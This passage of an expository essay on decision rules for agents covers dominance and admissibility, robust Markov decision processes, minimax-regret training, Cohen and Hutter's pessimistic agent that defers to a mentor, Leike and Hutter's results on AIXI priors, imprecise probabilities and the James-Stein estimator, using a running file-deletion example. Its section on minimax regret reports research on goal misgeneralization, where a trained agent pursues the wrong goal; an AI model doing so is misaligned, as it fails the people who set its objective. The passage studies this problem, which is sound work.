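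Because policies can randomize, there are infinitely many of them, so the existence of an undominated worst-case optimum needs a proof. Abate and colleagues prove it for all rectangular robust Markov decision processes. A short alternative proof uses a full-support belief, which gives some probability to every part of the uncertainty set, and selects the worst-case optimum with the highest average return under that belief. Any policy that dominated this one would also be a worst-case optimum, and its average return would be higher because returns vary continuously with the transition probabilities. This contradicts the selected policy having the highest average.

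### Breaking the tie

Abate and colleagues call a policy "optimal robust best-effort" if it is optimal in the worst case and no other policy dominates it. Their algorithm finds one by narrowing the candidates in up to four passes, stopping once a single policy is left.

1. Robust value iteration finds the policies with the highest worst-case return.
2. A second run, restricted to those policies, keeps the ones with the highest return under the most favorable transition function.
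3. The algorithm then looks at what happens as the probabilities in each position start to move from the worst case toward the best case, and keeps the actions whose return rises fastest.
4. It does the same at the other end of the line, and keeps the actions whose return is rising most slowly as the probabilities reach the best case. Their returns just short of the best case are the highest.

If a single policy is the best at any of these passes, it beats each remaining policy under some transition function, so none of them can dominate it. In the two-position example, the second pass is enough, since 6.2 is more than 4.5. The third would also have worked, because starting from x = 0, the return of "always a₂" rises by about 32.7 per unit of x, twice the rate for "always a₁".

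If policies are still tied after all four passes, any of them can be chosen. This is because a policy's return, as a function of the probabilities in one position, is one linear function divided by another. Its values and slopes at two points determine it on the line between them, so the tied policies have equal returns all along the line from worst case to best case. Abate and colleagues show that if this line runs through the interior of the uncertainty set, a tied policy that does better than another on one side of the line must do worse on the other side. If the line runs along an edge of the set, they move the best-case point slightly inward and optimize there instead.

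The second pass is somewhat questionable because it replaces a rule based only on the worst case with one based only on the best. Suppose there are four possible transition functions, and two policies have returns of 0, 5, 5, 5 and 0, 1, 1, 6. Neither dominates the other. The algorithm chooses the second policy because its best return is 6 rather than 5, although most people would surely prefer the first. Avoiding dominated policies doesn't require this choice. Maximizing the average return over the set, as in the short existence argument, also gives an undominated policy, and with equal weights it would choose the first one here.

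To see how ordinary software handles ties, Abate and colleagues ran PRISM, a popular tool for analyzing Markov decision processes, on a grid that an agent has to cross in as few steps as possible. The agent sometimes slips and stays where it is, and hitting an obstacle sends it back to the start. For each direction, the agent can choose between two versions of the move. In the first it slips with a fixed probability p, and in the second with an unknown probability between some lower value and p. Both have the same worst case, and the second is never worse than the first. The researchers varied the size of the grid, the obstacles and the order in which the model listed the two versions.

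| Positions | Better action listed | PRISM picks it | After second pass | Time, PRISM alone | Time with second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | last | 21.9% | 100% | 2.0 s | 3.9 s |
| 10,000 | last | 21.2% | 100% | 48.9 s | 54.4 s |
| 10,000 | in random order | 39.3% | 100% | 54.9 s | 61.2 s |
| 10,000 | first | 85.4% | 100% | 51.0 s | 56.5 s |

So whether the agent used the better move depended largely on the order of lines in a file. A second test used the researchers' own planner, on grids where the two slipping probabilities were linked. With 900 positions and the better action listed last, the planner alone never chose that action, but with either tie-break it always did. With the actions in random order, the planner took 163.4 seconds alone, 171.9 seconds when it also compared slopes, and 273.8 seconds with the best-case pass.

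The tests show that the tie-break adds little computation. They provide less evidence of how much it helps, because the researchers built a tie into every move and reported how often the planner chose the better action, but not how many steps this saved.

A small change in reward can also break an exact tie. Suppose that in the two-position example each use of a₁ earned an extra reward of 0.001. At x = 0 the policy "always a₁" would then return 0.01 and every other policy would return less. It would be the only worst-case optimum and therefore undominated, so the algorithm would stop at the first pass. The agent would give up about 1.7 points at x = 0.5 to gain at most 0.01 at x = 0. Abate and colleagues name policies that are nearly optimal in the worst case as the next thing to study. Using such policies would require a choice about how much of the guarantee to give up for better results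 elsewhere, and dominance provides no basis for that choice.

### The same problem in operations research

Operations researchers had encountered these ties a decade earlier. Robust optimization chooses a plan, such as a portfolio or a production schedule, for the worst scenario in an uncertainty set. *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) showed that, for linear problems, the standard method can return a plan that another plan dominates. Iancu and Trichakis called a worst-case optimum "Pareto robustly optimal" if no other worst-case optimum dominates it. In experiments on portfolios, inventories and project schedules, they found substantial potential gains with little extra computation.

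*Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) summarizes their recipe, which adds a step that selects, from the worst-case optima, the plan that does best in one further scenario from the interior of the uncertainty set. One scenario is enough because in a linear problem one plan's advantage over another is a linear function of the scenario. If that function is zero at an interior point and positive somewhere, it is negative on the opposite side. So a plan that dominated the chosen one would also have to beat it at the interior point, which is impossible.

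This method lets the designer pick a typical scenario instead of the luckiest one, but it doesn't carry over directly to Markov decision processes. Returns in those processes are ratios, so one policy's advantage over another can be zero at a single interior point and positive all around it, which is why Abate and colleagues need slopes.

Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020) later found, in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*, that the definition itself fails when part of the plan can wait for information. In their example from radiation therapy, two parts of a tumor each need a dose between 50 and 60, and the exact requirements become known only halfway through treatment. The doctor gives one dose before that point and one after, each between 20 and 40, and wants the total to be as low as possible because healthy tissue absorbs part of it.

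If the doctor fixes both doses in advance, they must add up to 60 to be safe. Every split of the 60 then gives the same result in every scenario, so no split dominates another, and a first dose of 35 looks as good as one of 25. But the doctor can adjust the second dose. If both parts turn out to need only 50, a patient who began with 25 can stop at 50, while a patient who began with 35 must receive at least 20 more and ends with 55. Starting with 25 never leads to a higher total than starting with 35. A first dose of 35 passes the comparison of fixed doses only because that comparison leaves out what the doctor can do later. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore compare whole plans, including the response to each possible measurement. In this example, their test rules out every first dose above 30.

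### A pessimist with a mentor

In robust planning, someone has to supply the uncertainty set, but the idealized agent in Cohen and Hutter's (2020) *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* builds its own as it learns. It starts with probabilities over a countable class of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards, and updates them by Bayes' rule. At every step it forms the set by taking the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95 percent. A policy's pessimistic value is its lowest expected reward under any model in the set, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

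An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. If that estimate exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the pessimistic value is 0, the lowest possible.

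This last provision deals with the kind of tie in the two-position example. If the agent were considering the model with x = 0, every policy would have a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent would ask for help. Policies can still tie at higher values. Cohen and Hutter break these ties arbitrarily, so the agent can still follow a policy that another dominates across the models it is considering. Their theorems hold however ties are broken, so a designer could add a dominance tie-break without weakening them.

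The theorems show that the agent's policy eventually earns at least as much as the mentor's, and that the probability of asking the mentor tends to zero. The safety result is that, for any event E that has never happened before and is simple enough to compute, the probability that the agent will never be the first to cause E approaches 1 as β approaches 1. This holds even if nobody has described E to the agent or thought of it.

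The proof uses a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens and predicts zero reward forever after that. Until E happens, all evidence fits both models equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays constant. If β is high enough, the second model always stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then either finds a better plan or asks the mentor.

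The safety in this argument comes entirely from the pessimism and the mentor. Causing E might earn a high reward under the true model, and a policy that causes it could easily be undominated. The theorem also applies equally to unprecedented events that everyone would welcome.

Keeping the probability of failure low can also require a β very close to 1. The bound on that probability is (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the twin's initial probability as a fraction of w. If w were one in a thousand and c one in a hundred, limiting the bound to 1 percent would require a β of at least 0.9999999. A long period of watching the mentor first would help by raising w. The result assumes that the true environment is in the agent's class of models.

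In an Alignment Forum post introducing the paper, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) wrote that the agent is "definitely not tractable" and that it is unclear how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. Rohin Shah commented that he saw value in agents that avoid drastic actions in new situations, but that a safe enough β might make the agent always defer.

### Minimax regret as a way to train

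When an agent learns by trial and error in simulation, a worst-case rule can determine which levels it trains on. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) instead proposed an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret is high. If neither the adversary nor the agent can improve further, the agent has a minimax-regret policy.

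The paper also characterizes the decision rules that training can implement when the choice of levels depends on the policy. They are exactly the rules that respect "total domination", in which one policy's worst result anywhere is better than another's best. This requirement is far weaker than admissibility, so choosing the levels adversarially doesn't by itself rule out dominated policies.

Regret has a clear advantage over worst-case return here. An adversary that minimizes return will find unsolvable levels, where every policy scores zero. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes against such an adversary. For most training distributions, about 80 percent of the levels the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels drawn at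 random. The mouse did badly even on ordinary mazes. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret will not favor one.

The paper's main subject is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. If the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. This policy is dominated because it does as well as going to the cheese when the cheese is in the corner and worse in most other mazes. An agent that exactly maximized expected return would avoid it as long as every maze had some probability in training, but training is never exact. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can come within ε of the best expected return whenever at most a fraction ε of levels distinguish the two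 goals. When those levels are rare, giving every maze some probability therefore does little to rule out the dominated policy.

The same tolerance has a different effect under minimax regret. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze and has no regret. A policy within ε of this optimum has a regret of at most ε in each maze, however rare, so its return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of mazes from the same space.

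The researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the true goal from the wrong one, then tested the agents only on such levels. Besides the corner maze, they used a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and another where the mouse opened chests with keys and could learn to hoard keys. To succeed, domain randomization needed about 10 percent of the training levels to separate the goals in the corner and key mazes, and about 1 percent in the dish maze. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze with 1 percent. The best of them, which edited copies of high-regret levels and used exact regret values, succeeded in all three mazes at every positive share tested, down to 0.001 percent.

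In the dish maze, domain randomization gradually recovered at a share of 0.1 percent when training continued past 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still performed worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods had after 200 million.

Exact regret values, however, require knowing the best possible return in each level, which the researchers could compute only because their mazes were small. The practical alternative is to estimate regret from the best return the agent has achieved so far. In the key maze, the agent seldom got a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimates understated its regret there, and the method that edits levels did worse than domain randomization. The adversary also has to be able to reach the relevant levels. When the training distribution contained none, training succeeded only when the edits could create them. And the reward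 signal has to be correct in rare levels, where designers have had the fewest chances to check it.

### Regret that no policy can remove

The mouse's guarantee depends on it seeing the whole maze. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied what happens when an agent cannot tell some levels apart. In their first example, two T-shaped mazes look identical, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for missing it. The agent can do no better than guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1 in both mazes. The example also includes ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

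| Policy | Regret, goal left | Regret, goal right | Regret, ordinary maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess in T-mazes, solve ordinary ones | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess in T-mazes, fail ordinary ones | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Both policies have a maximum regret of 1, and no policy has a lower maximum, so both are minimax-regret policies even though the first dominates the second. During training, an adversary that maximizes regret ends up choosing each T-maze half the time and never choosing ordinary mazes, so the agent stops practicing on the mazes where it could still improve.

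In another test, the agent must pull the one correct lever out of 64. Sometimes it can see which lever is correct. When it can't, the stakes are ten times higher. Guessing blindly gives a regret of about 19.7, while pulling a wrong lever when the correct one is visible gives a regret of only 2. A policy that always ignores the visible answer can therefore still be a minimax-regret policy, because ignoring it doesn't raise the maximum regret. Standard regret-based training produced a policy that chose effectively at random even when the answer was visible.

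Beukman and colleagues respond by solving a series of games, starting with the ordinary minimax-regret game. Its solution fixes the agent's behavior in every history that can arise in the levels the adversary chose. The next game covers the remaining levels with that behavior held fixed, and the process repeats until no levels are left. Each round keeps the original bound on regret and never increases the worst regret on the remaining levels. In practice, they ran only a few rounds.

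The resulting agent always pulled the right lever when the answer was visible. The researchers also trained four simulated robots to walk. An adversary could instead make the robots guess a hidden action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the robots' walking scores, averaged over ten runs.

| Robot | Standard regret-based training | With refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | 321 |
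| Hopper | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 344 |

The gains are large because the researchers designed the tests to contain regret that no policy could remove. They say such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because imperfect estimates of regret happen to hide it. They expect it to matter more as estimates improve and environments become more complex.

The refinement does not eliminate every dominated policy either. Suppose two actions do equally well in the two T-mazes, but one is worse in a third maze that looks the same. The first round may choose the worse action, and later rounds cannot change it, because the agent cannot tell that it is in the third maze. A direct check for dominance would reject the worse action, since it compares results in all three mazes.

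### Uncertainty sets that are too wide or too narrow

Adding a dominance tie-break to a worst-case rule never weakens the rule's guarantee, and it can prevent harm when wasting performance causes harm, as with the extra dose of radiation. But the tie-break's recommendations depend on which possibilities the designer has put in the set.

If the set of states is too wide, the worst-case comparison can stop favouring caution. Suppose the agent with the disk-space problem also allows for a state in which the disk fails and every act scores −200. All three acts now tie in the worst case. Removing the dominated one leaves Delete and Ask, and a best-case pass like that of Abate and colleagues picks Delete, because its best score is 10 and Ask's is 8. Adding this state therefore makes the rule recommend deletion, which it previously avoided, even though nothing the agent does affects the outcome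 if the disk fails. Minimax regret would still pick Ask, since no act has any regret in the new state. It works less well in a state like the T-mazes, where the agent cannot avoid a large regret whatever it does.

When the set of states is too narrow, the tie-break can make things worse. If the designer leaves out the state in which the folder is the only copy, Delete scores higher than Ask in both remaining states, so the worst-case rule and dominance both rule out Ask. A tie-break favors policies that do better in cases other than the worst, so it tends to replace an idle policy with an active one. This is an improvement if the set describes those cases correctly. But if the set omits a hazard that only an active policy can run into, the idle policy was safer, and the comparison could not have shown this.

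Cohen and Hutter's threshold β explicitly controls which models the agent considers. Lowering it may exclude the only model that predicts a particular danger, while raising it adds more models that predict bad outcomes and leads the agent to ask for help more often. Dominance can't be used to choose β, because it compares policies only across the models already in the set.

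## How much the rule leaves open

The more states an agent allows for, the fewer acts the admissibility rule eliminates. In the disk-space problem, Ask dominates Leave. But the agent might also consider a state D, in which the folder is backed up but the user is giving a talk, and the audience would see the question on the screen.

| Act | A: unneeded | B: needed, backed up | C: only copy | D: backed up, user presenting |
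|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 4 | −100 | 4 |
| Ask | 8 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leave does better than Ask in state D and better than Delete in state C, and no lottery over Ask and Delete does as well as Leave in both states. All three acts are now admissible. D counts as much as any other state, however unlikely it is.

Adding a state can also remove an act, but only if some other option had exactly the same payoffs in every earlier state and does better in the new one. Otherwise the admissible set stays the same or grows. If payoffs were independent random numbers, the chance that one given act beat another in every state would be 1 in 8 with three states and about 1 in a million with twenty. Real payoffs are less random, since an act that is wasteful in one state is often wasteful in others, but a long enough list of states can still make almost any act admissible.

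### A class of environments in which every policy survives

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the rule eliminates no policies for one very broad set of environments. They studied AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a prior over a vast class of environments, updates it by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which here means admissible, with environments as the states and expected discounted reward as the payoff. Leike and Hutter showed that every other policy is Pareto optimal too.

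In their framework, the agent acts, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the cycle repeats. The class contains every environment that is "lower semicomputable", meaning that a program can approximate its probabilities from below, getting ever closer, but may be unable to compute how close it is. The probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1, and one can read the shortfall as the chance that the environment ends. Observations may depend on the agent's past actions but not on its future ones.

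To prove this, suppose some policy σ dominated a policy π. Then σ would earn more than π in at least one environment, so the two policies must choose different actions after some shared history h. Now consider an environment that produces the observations and rewards in h whatever the agent does. If the agent then takes the action that π prescribes, it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, and otherwise it gets 0 forever. Both policies earn the same up to that point, but π earns more from then on, so σ cannot dominate π.

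Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each one keeps a particular rival from dominating π. A program for it needs to contain only the finite history h and one action, so the environment is computable even if π is not.

A rival policy that asks about the first folder does not dominate a policy that deletes every folder it finds without asking, because the class of environments includes one in which deleting that folder brings perfect rewards forever and asking about it brings none. Nobody would design an agent around this possibility, but the rule gives no grounds for ignoring it.

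A smaller class of environments doesn't necessarily help. The buddy environments have finitely many internal positions, so the result also holds for the class of all finite partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent gets only partial information about its position. The 2015 theorem covered deterministic policies and classes that include all lower semicomputable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends it to all policies and to any class that includes a narrower set of computable environments.

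Requiring a full-support belief doesn't narrow the choice much either. AIXI's prior gives every environment in the class a positive weight, but many priors do that, and for almost any policy, Leike and Hutter can construct one that makes AIXI imitate it. Given a computable policy π, they start from an ordinary prior over the class and add one extra environment with a large weight. This environment behaves just as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation.

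With ε = 0.01, the agent assigns about 99 percent probability to this environment, so it expects less than 0.01 from any deviation. It therefore follows π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. As with the twin world-model in Cohen and Hutter's safety proof, the agent can get no evidence against the threat until it deviates. In that proof, the threat only kept the agent from causing unprecedented events, but here it can keep the agent following any policy, including one of doing nothing.

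Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI's optimality depends on the choice of prior. They also consider weak asymptotic optimality, which does not depend on the prior and requires the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value to shrink to zero over time. An agent can meet this standard by entering a trap where rewards are low and the best policy is simple. Meeting it in general also requires exploratory actions that the agent itself expects to lose a lot of reward or be very dangerous.

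The triviality result depends on the environment supplying the rewards, so that any action can turn out to be the right one. If the designers fix the goal in advance, the environment can still respond to an action in any way, but it can't change what counts as success. Suppose the goal is to deliver a report. An agent that irreversibly destroys the only copy before sending it fails in every possible environment, so a plan that keeps the report and might deliver it can dominate one that destroys it. The rule can therefore be useful in controller design even when the environment may behave in any way.

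### Between one belief and none

An agent often has some evidence about the probabilities, but not enough to settle on a single number. For example, the logs in the first section narrow the frequency of only copies to between 0.9 and 10.9 percent. The agent can then keep a set of beliefs containing every probability assignment the evidence allows, and compare acts under all of them.

Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares the main rules for doing this. Two of them extend the idea of an undominated act:

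- Under **maximality**, which the statistician Peter Walley defended, an act survives unless some single rival has a higher expected utility under every belief in the set.
- Under **E-admissibility**, which the philosopher Isaac Levi developed from an earlier suggestion by I. J. Good, an act survives if it has the highest expected utility under at least one belief in the set.

If the set contains only one belief, both rules reduce to maximizing expected utility. Troffaes applies them after removing the weakly dominated acts, since they could otherwise permit an act like Leave when beliefs lack full support.

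Once Leave is ruled out, the disk-space problem depends only on p, the probability of C. Delete has the higher expected utility when p is below 1/51, or about 2 percent. If the evidence puts p between 0.5 and 5 percent, Delete is better by about 1.5 points at the lower end and Ask is better by 3.1 at the upper end, so both acts survive. If the evidence puts p between 3 and 10 percent, Ask is better throughout that range, so only Ask survives. Unlike plain admissibility, these rules can forbid deletion, provided someone can justify a lower limit for p above the threshold.

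The two rules always agree when there are only two acts. Troffaes gives an example where they differ, using six bets on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 28 and 70 percent.

| Bet | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Maximal | E-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | yes | no |
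| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | no | no |

No bet in the table dominates another state by state, so a check that ignores lotteries leaves all six. The limits on the coin's probability then rule out bets 4 and 6, because bet 5 is better than bet 4 whenever the probability of heads is above 26 percent, and bet 1 is better than bet 6 whenever it is below 75 percent.

Bet 5 is never the best choice, because bet 2 beats it when heads is unlikely, bet 3 beats it when heads is likely, and those ranges overlap. It is still maximal because neither bet beats it under every belief. However, choosing bet 2 with a probability of 20 percent and bet 3 otherwise gives an average of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, while bet 5 pays only 2.35. Bet 5 thus resembles Hedge in the earlier betting example. E-admissibility already rejects it, and maximality does too once the agent can randomize.

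The worst-case rule for sets of beliefs selects the act with the highest minimum expected utility, which is also bet 5. That rule usually picks a single act even when the agent knows nothing. Under maximality and E-admissibility, widening the set of beliefs never reduces the number of permitted acts and often increases it.

An agent can't start with every possible belief, however prudent that seems, and rely on evidence to narrow the set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains this problem under the heading of belief inertia. Suppose the agent allows every p from 0 to 1 and then finds a log entry that is a thousand times likelier if the folder is not an only copy. Most starting values of p fall sharply, but one close enough to 1 still ends up at 50 percent, and another at 99 percent, so the updated set again covers everything from 0 to 1.

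If the agent had started with a range from 1 to 90 percent, the same log entry would have brought the upper limit below 1 percent, and Delete would have been the only option left. Walley accepted that an agent starting from total ignorance learns nothing from evidence, and recommended starting close to total ignorance instead. The philosopher Susanna Rinard has argued that a completely open range is never a legitimate state of belief. On either view, someone has to exclude the extreme beliefs before any evidence arrives, and in the folder example that decision determines whether the agent may ever delete anything.

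### Two bets that are each optional

The two-folder example showed that admissible choices can combine into a dominated plan. An agent that uses a set of beliefs can make this mistake even when it knows in advance which choices it will face and never changes its mind. Elga (2010) used this to argue against such sets in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*.

Let H be some claim, for instance that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent cares only about money, and it knows that someone will offer it A and then immediately B.

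| Plan | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both | 5 | 5 |
| Accept only A | −10 | 15 |
| Accept only B | 15 | −10 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent's beliefs put the probability of H anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. On its own, A is worth accepting if the probability is below 60 percent, and B is worth accepting if it is above 40 percent. The agent's range includes values on both sides of each threshold, so maximality and E-admissibility allow it to refuse A and then, moments later, B. An agent that refuses both gets nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed it $5.

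An agent with a single probability can't make this mistake, because refusing A requires a probability of at least 60 percent and refusing B requires at most 40 percent. Elga concluded that a perfectly rational agent always has precise probabilities, since no acceptable rule for using a range would forbid refusing both and still leave B optional when someone offers it alone.

Elga considered several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could evaluate every bet at the midpoint of its range, here 45 percent, and it would then accept both. But it would also put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and the reason for using a range was that the evidence didn't justify such precision. The agent could instead narrow its range after each choice, so that refusing A leaves it with 60 to 80 percent. Elga objects that making a choice gives the agent no evidence about H, just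 as putting on a rain poncho gives someone no evidence about the weather.

A more promising reply is that the agent should choose whole plans, so that refusing A would also commit it to accepting B. Elga answers with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. In one situation, Sally is offered B after refusing A. In another, she is offered B without ever having been offered A. Each choice about B has the same consequences in both situations, so Elga argues that refusing B can't be irrational in the first and rational in the second. A plan gives Sally no reason to accept B unless she minds breaking plans, and she doesn't, because she cares only about money.

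The objection matters less for someone designing an agent than for someone asking what Sally should do once A is gone. A designer who knows that both bets are coming chooses among the four rows of the table. Three are E-admissible for a range of 10 to 80 percent, and the fourth, refusing both, is strictly dominated, so the designer can rule it out without assigning H a precise probability. The drawback is the number of plans, since thirty yes-or-no choices in a row give more than a billion, even before the plans take account of anything the agent learns along the way.

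Remembering refused options requires less foresight. When B arrives, the agent recalls that it refused A, sees that refusing B too would complete a dominated sequence, and accepts B. This rule always avoids the dominated row, but it is not always cautious. Once the agent has refused A, it can no longer get the sure $5, and accepting B exchanges a certain zero for a bet that loses $10 if H is false. Under one of the agent's own beliefs, that bet has an expected loss of $7.50. In the example of the two document summaries, in the section on expected utility, memory only stopped the agent from accepting a worse version of something it had given up, but here it forces the agent to gamble because of an offer that is no longer available.

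Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* shows that the worst-case rule for sets of beliefs avoids the problem in another way, by having the agent look ahead to its own second choice. If it accepts A, adding B will guarantee $5, while refusing B would leave it with a worst expected result of −$5, so it knows it will accept B. If it refuses A, B on its own will have a worst expected result of −$7.50, so it knows it will refuse B and end with nothing. Comparing $5 with $0, it accepts A and then B.

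Chandler proves that an agent following this rule never refuses both bets, whatever the range, as long as it correctly foresees its own beliefs and choices. An agent using E-admissibility can refuse both even with this foresight. Suppose the agent's set includes certainty that H is true and certainty that H is false, and that it expects to decide about B by tossing a coin. If H is certainly true, refusing A is worth $7.50 on average and accepting it is worth −$2.50, so the agent may refuse A. It may then refuse B because B would lose money if H is false.

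Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that the argument does not rule out the worst-case rule, but noted that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. Suppose a fair coin has landed out of sight, and the agent can take a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50. A sealed card says either "heads" or "tails", and the agent has no idea which, so its probability for "heads" on the card ranges from 0 to 1.

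Now someone offers to tell the agent for free whether the card matches the coin. If the agent hears that they match, its probability that the coin landed heads becomes its probability that the card says "heads", which could be anything. The same happens if it hears that they don't match. Either way, the bet's worst expected value falls to −$5 and the agent refuses it. Since the agent can foresee this, it would pay up to $2.50 not to hear the answer, even though its safety is supposed to come from asking questions.

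Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2015) treats this as a conflict between two attractive positions: that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, and that rational agents may have imprecise beliefs. Their earlier paper, *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014), defended imprecise beliefs against Elga. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a decision rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets. They also point out that Elga's reasoning would equally show that no two goods are ever incommensurable, which seems too strong.

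### Estimates that are dominated only together

The bets concern the same event, but the statistician Charles Stein discovered that decisions about unrelated quantities can also combine into a dominated strategy.

Suppose a statistician wants to estimate ten unknown quantities and has one measurement of each. The measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The loss is the sum of the ten squared estimation errors. An estimator's risk is its average loss for given true values, and lower risk is better.

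The obvious method is to report each measurement as the estimate. As *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* notes, the total risk then equals the number of quantities whatever their true values are, so here it is always 10. This method is admissible for one or two quantities, but Stein (1956) proved in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* that it is inadmissible for three or more.

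James and Stein later gave an explicit estimator that does better. For p quantities it multiplies every measurement by

1 − (p − 2)/S,

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. With ten quantities and S = 40, the factor is 1 − 8/40, so every estimate is 20 percent closer to zero than the measurement. Shrinking helps because measurement errors inflate S. On average it exceeds the sum of the squared true values by 10.

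The risk of this estimator is p − (p − 2)² E[1/S], where E[1/S] is the average of 1/S over possible measurements. That average is positive, so the risk is always below p. When all ten true values are zero, E[1/S] is 1/8 and the risk is 10 − 64/8 = 2. As the true values move away from zero, S grows and the risk approaches 10.

The quantities can be unrelated. The blog post *Stein's Paradox* gives the examples of the mass of the moon, the price of coffee and the temperature in Rome. Shrinking toward any fixed point other than zero also works.

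The quantities are connected only by the decision to add up their errors. The estimator reduces the total error, but it can make the estimate of one quantity worse, especially if that quantity lies far from zero while the rest lie close to it. An astronomer who cares only about the moon and a trader who cares only about coffee therefore have no reason to adopt it. Similarly, refusing both of Elga's bets is a mistake only for someone who would collect the winnings from both.

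The James-Stein estimator dominates the usual method, which is another example of one worst-case optimum dominating another. No estimator can keep its risk below 10 by a fixed margin for all true values, so the two methods are equally good when judged only by their highest risk.

Dominance does better here, but it also permits a method that nobody would use. An estimator that ignores the measurements and returns 7 for every quantity has no error if all ten true values are 7. Any estimator that dominated it would also need zero risk in that case, so it would have to return 7 for every set of measurements that could arise when the true values are 7. Normally distributed errors can produce any measurements, so it would have to return 7 all the time (strictly, with probability 1). So no estimator dominates the constant one, which makes it admissible.

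| Estimator | Risk, all values 0 | Risk, all values 3 | Risk, all values 7 | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the measurements | 10 | 10 | 10 | no |
| James-Stein | 2 | 9.3 | 9.9 | no |
| Always answer 7 | 490 | 160 | 0 | yes |

The James-Stein estimator fails the test because its factor becomes negative when S is below 8, which turns positive measurements into negative estimates. Replacing the factor with zero in those cases lowers the risk.

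Both rejected estimators are reasonable choices, with a risk that never exceeds 10. The admissible one ignores the data, and its risk has no upper limit. The rule rejects each of the other two because a better estimator exists, and a statistician who can find the better estimator should use it. But admissibility alone gives no reason to prefer the better estimator to one that always answers 7.

### What can choose among the survivors

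Ruling out dominated strategies can leave both Delete and Ask, or even every possible policy, so an agent needs another way to make the final choice. It could act on a single belief, apply a worst-case rule, take a default action or let a human decide.

A single belief gives an answer unless there is a tie, but the answer can depend on which probability is arbitrarily chosen. Suppose again that the evidence puts the probability of an only copy between 0.5 and 5 percent. The midpoint is 2.75 percent, which favors Ask. Someone who thinks in ratios might prefer 1.6 percent, about three times the lower limit and a third of the upper one, and that value favors Delete.

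The worst-case rule is more stable in this example. Both acts do worst when the probability of an only copy is 5 percent, where Ask's expected utility is 3.1 points higher. But the choice depends on the upper limit of the range, which may be the number with the weakest evidence. An agent that uses this rule may also avoid learning more, as with the sealed card.

A default action needs no further calculation. The agent keeps to the default unless some alternative is better under every belief in its set. When the range is 0.5 to 5 percent, an agent whose default is Ask will ask, while one whose default is Delete will delete the folder. The agent that defaults to Ask deletes only when the whole range lies below 1/51. The protection therefore comes from the person who chose the default. Defaults can also lead to dominated plans. An agent that refuses every bet by default turns down both of Elga's,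 unless it considers them together and sees that accepting both is better under every belief.

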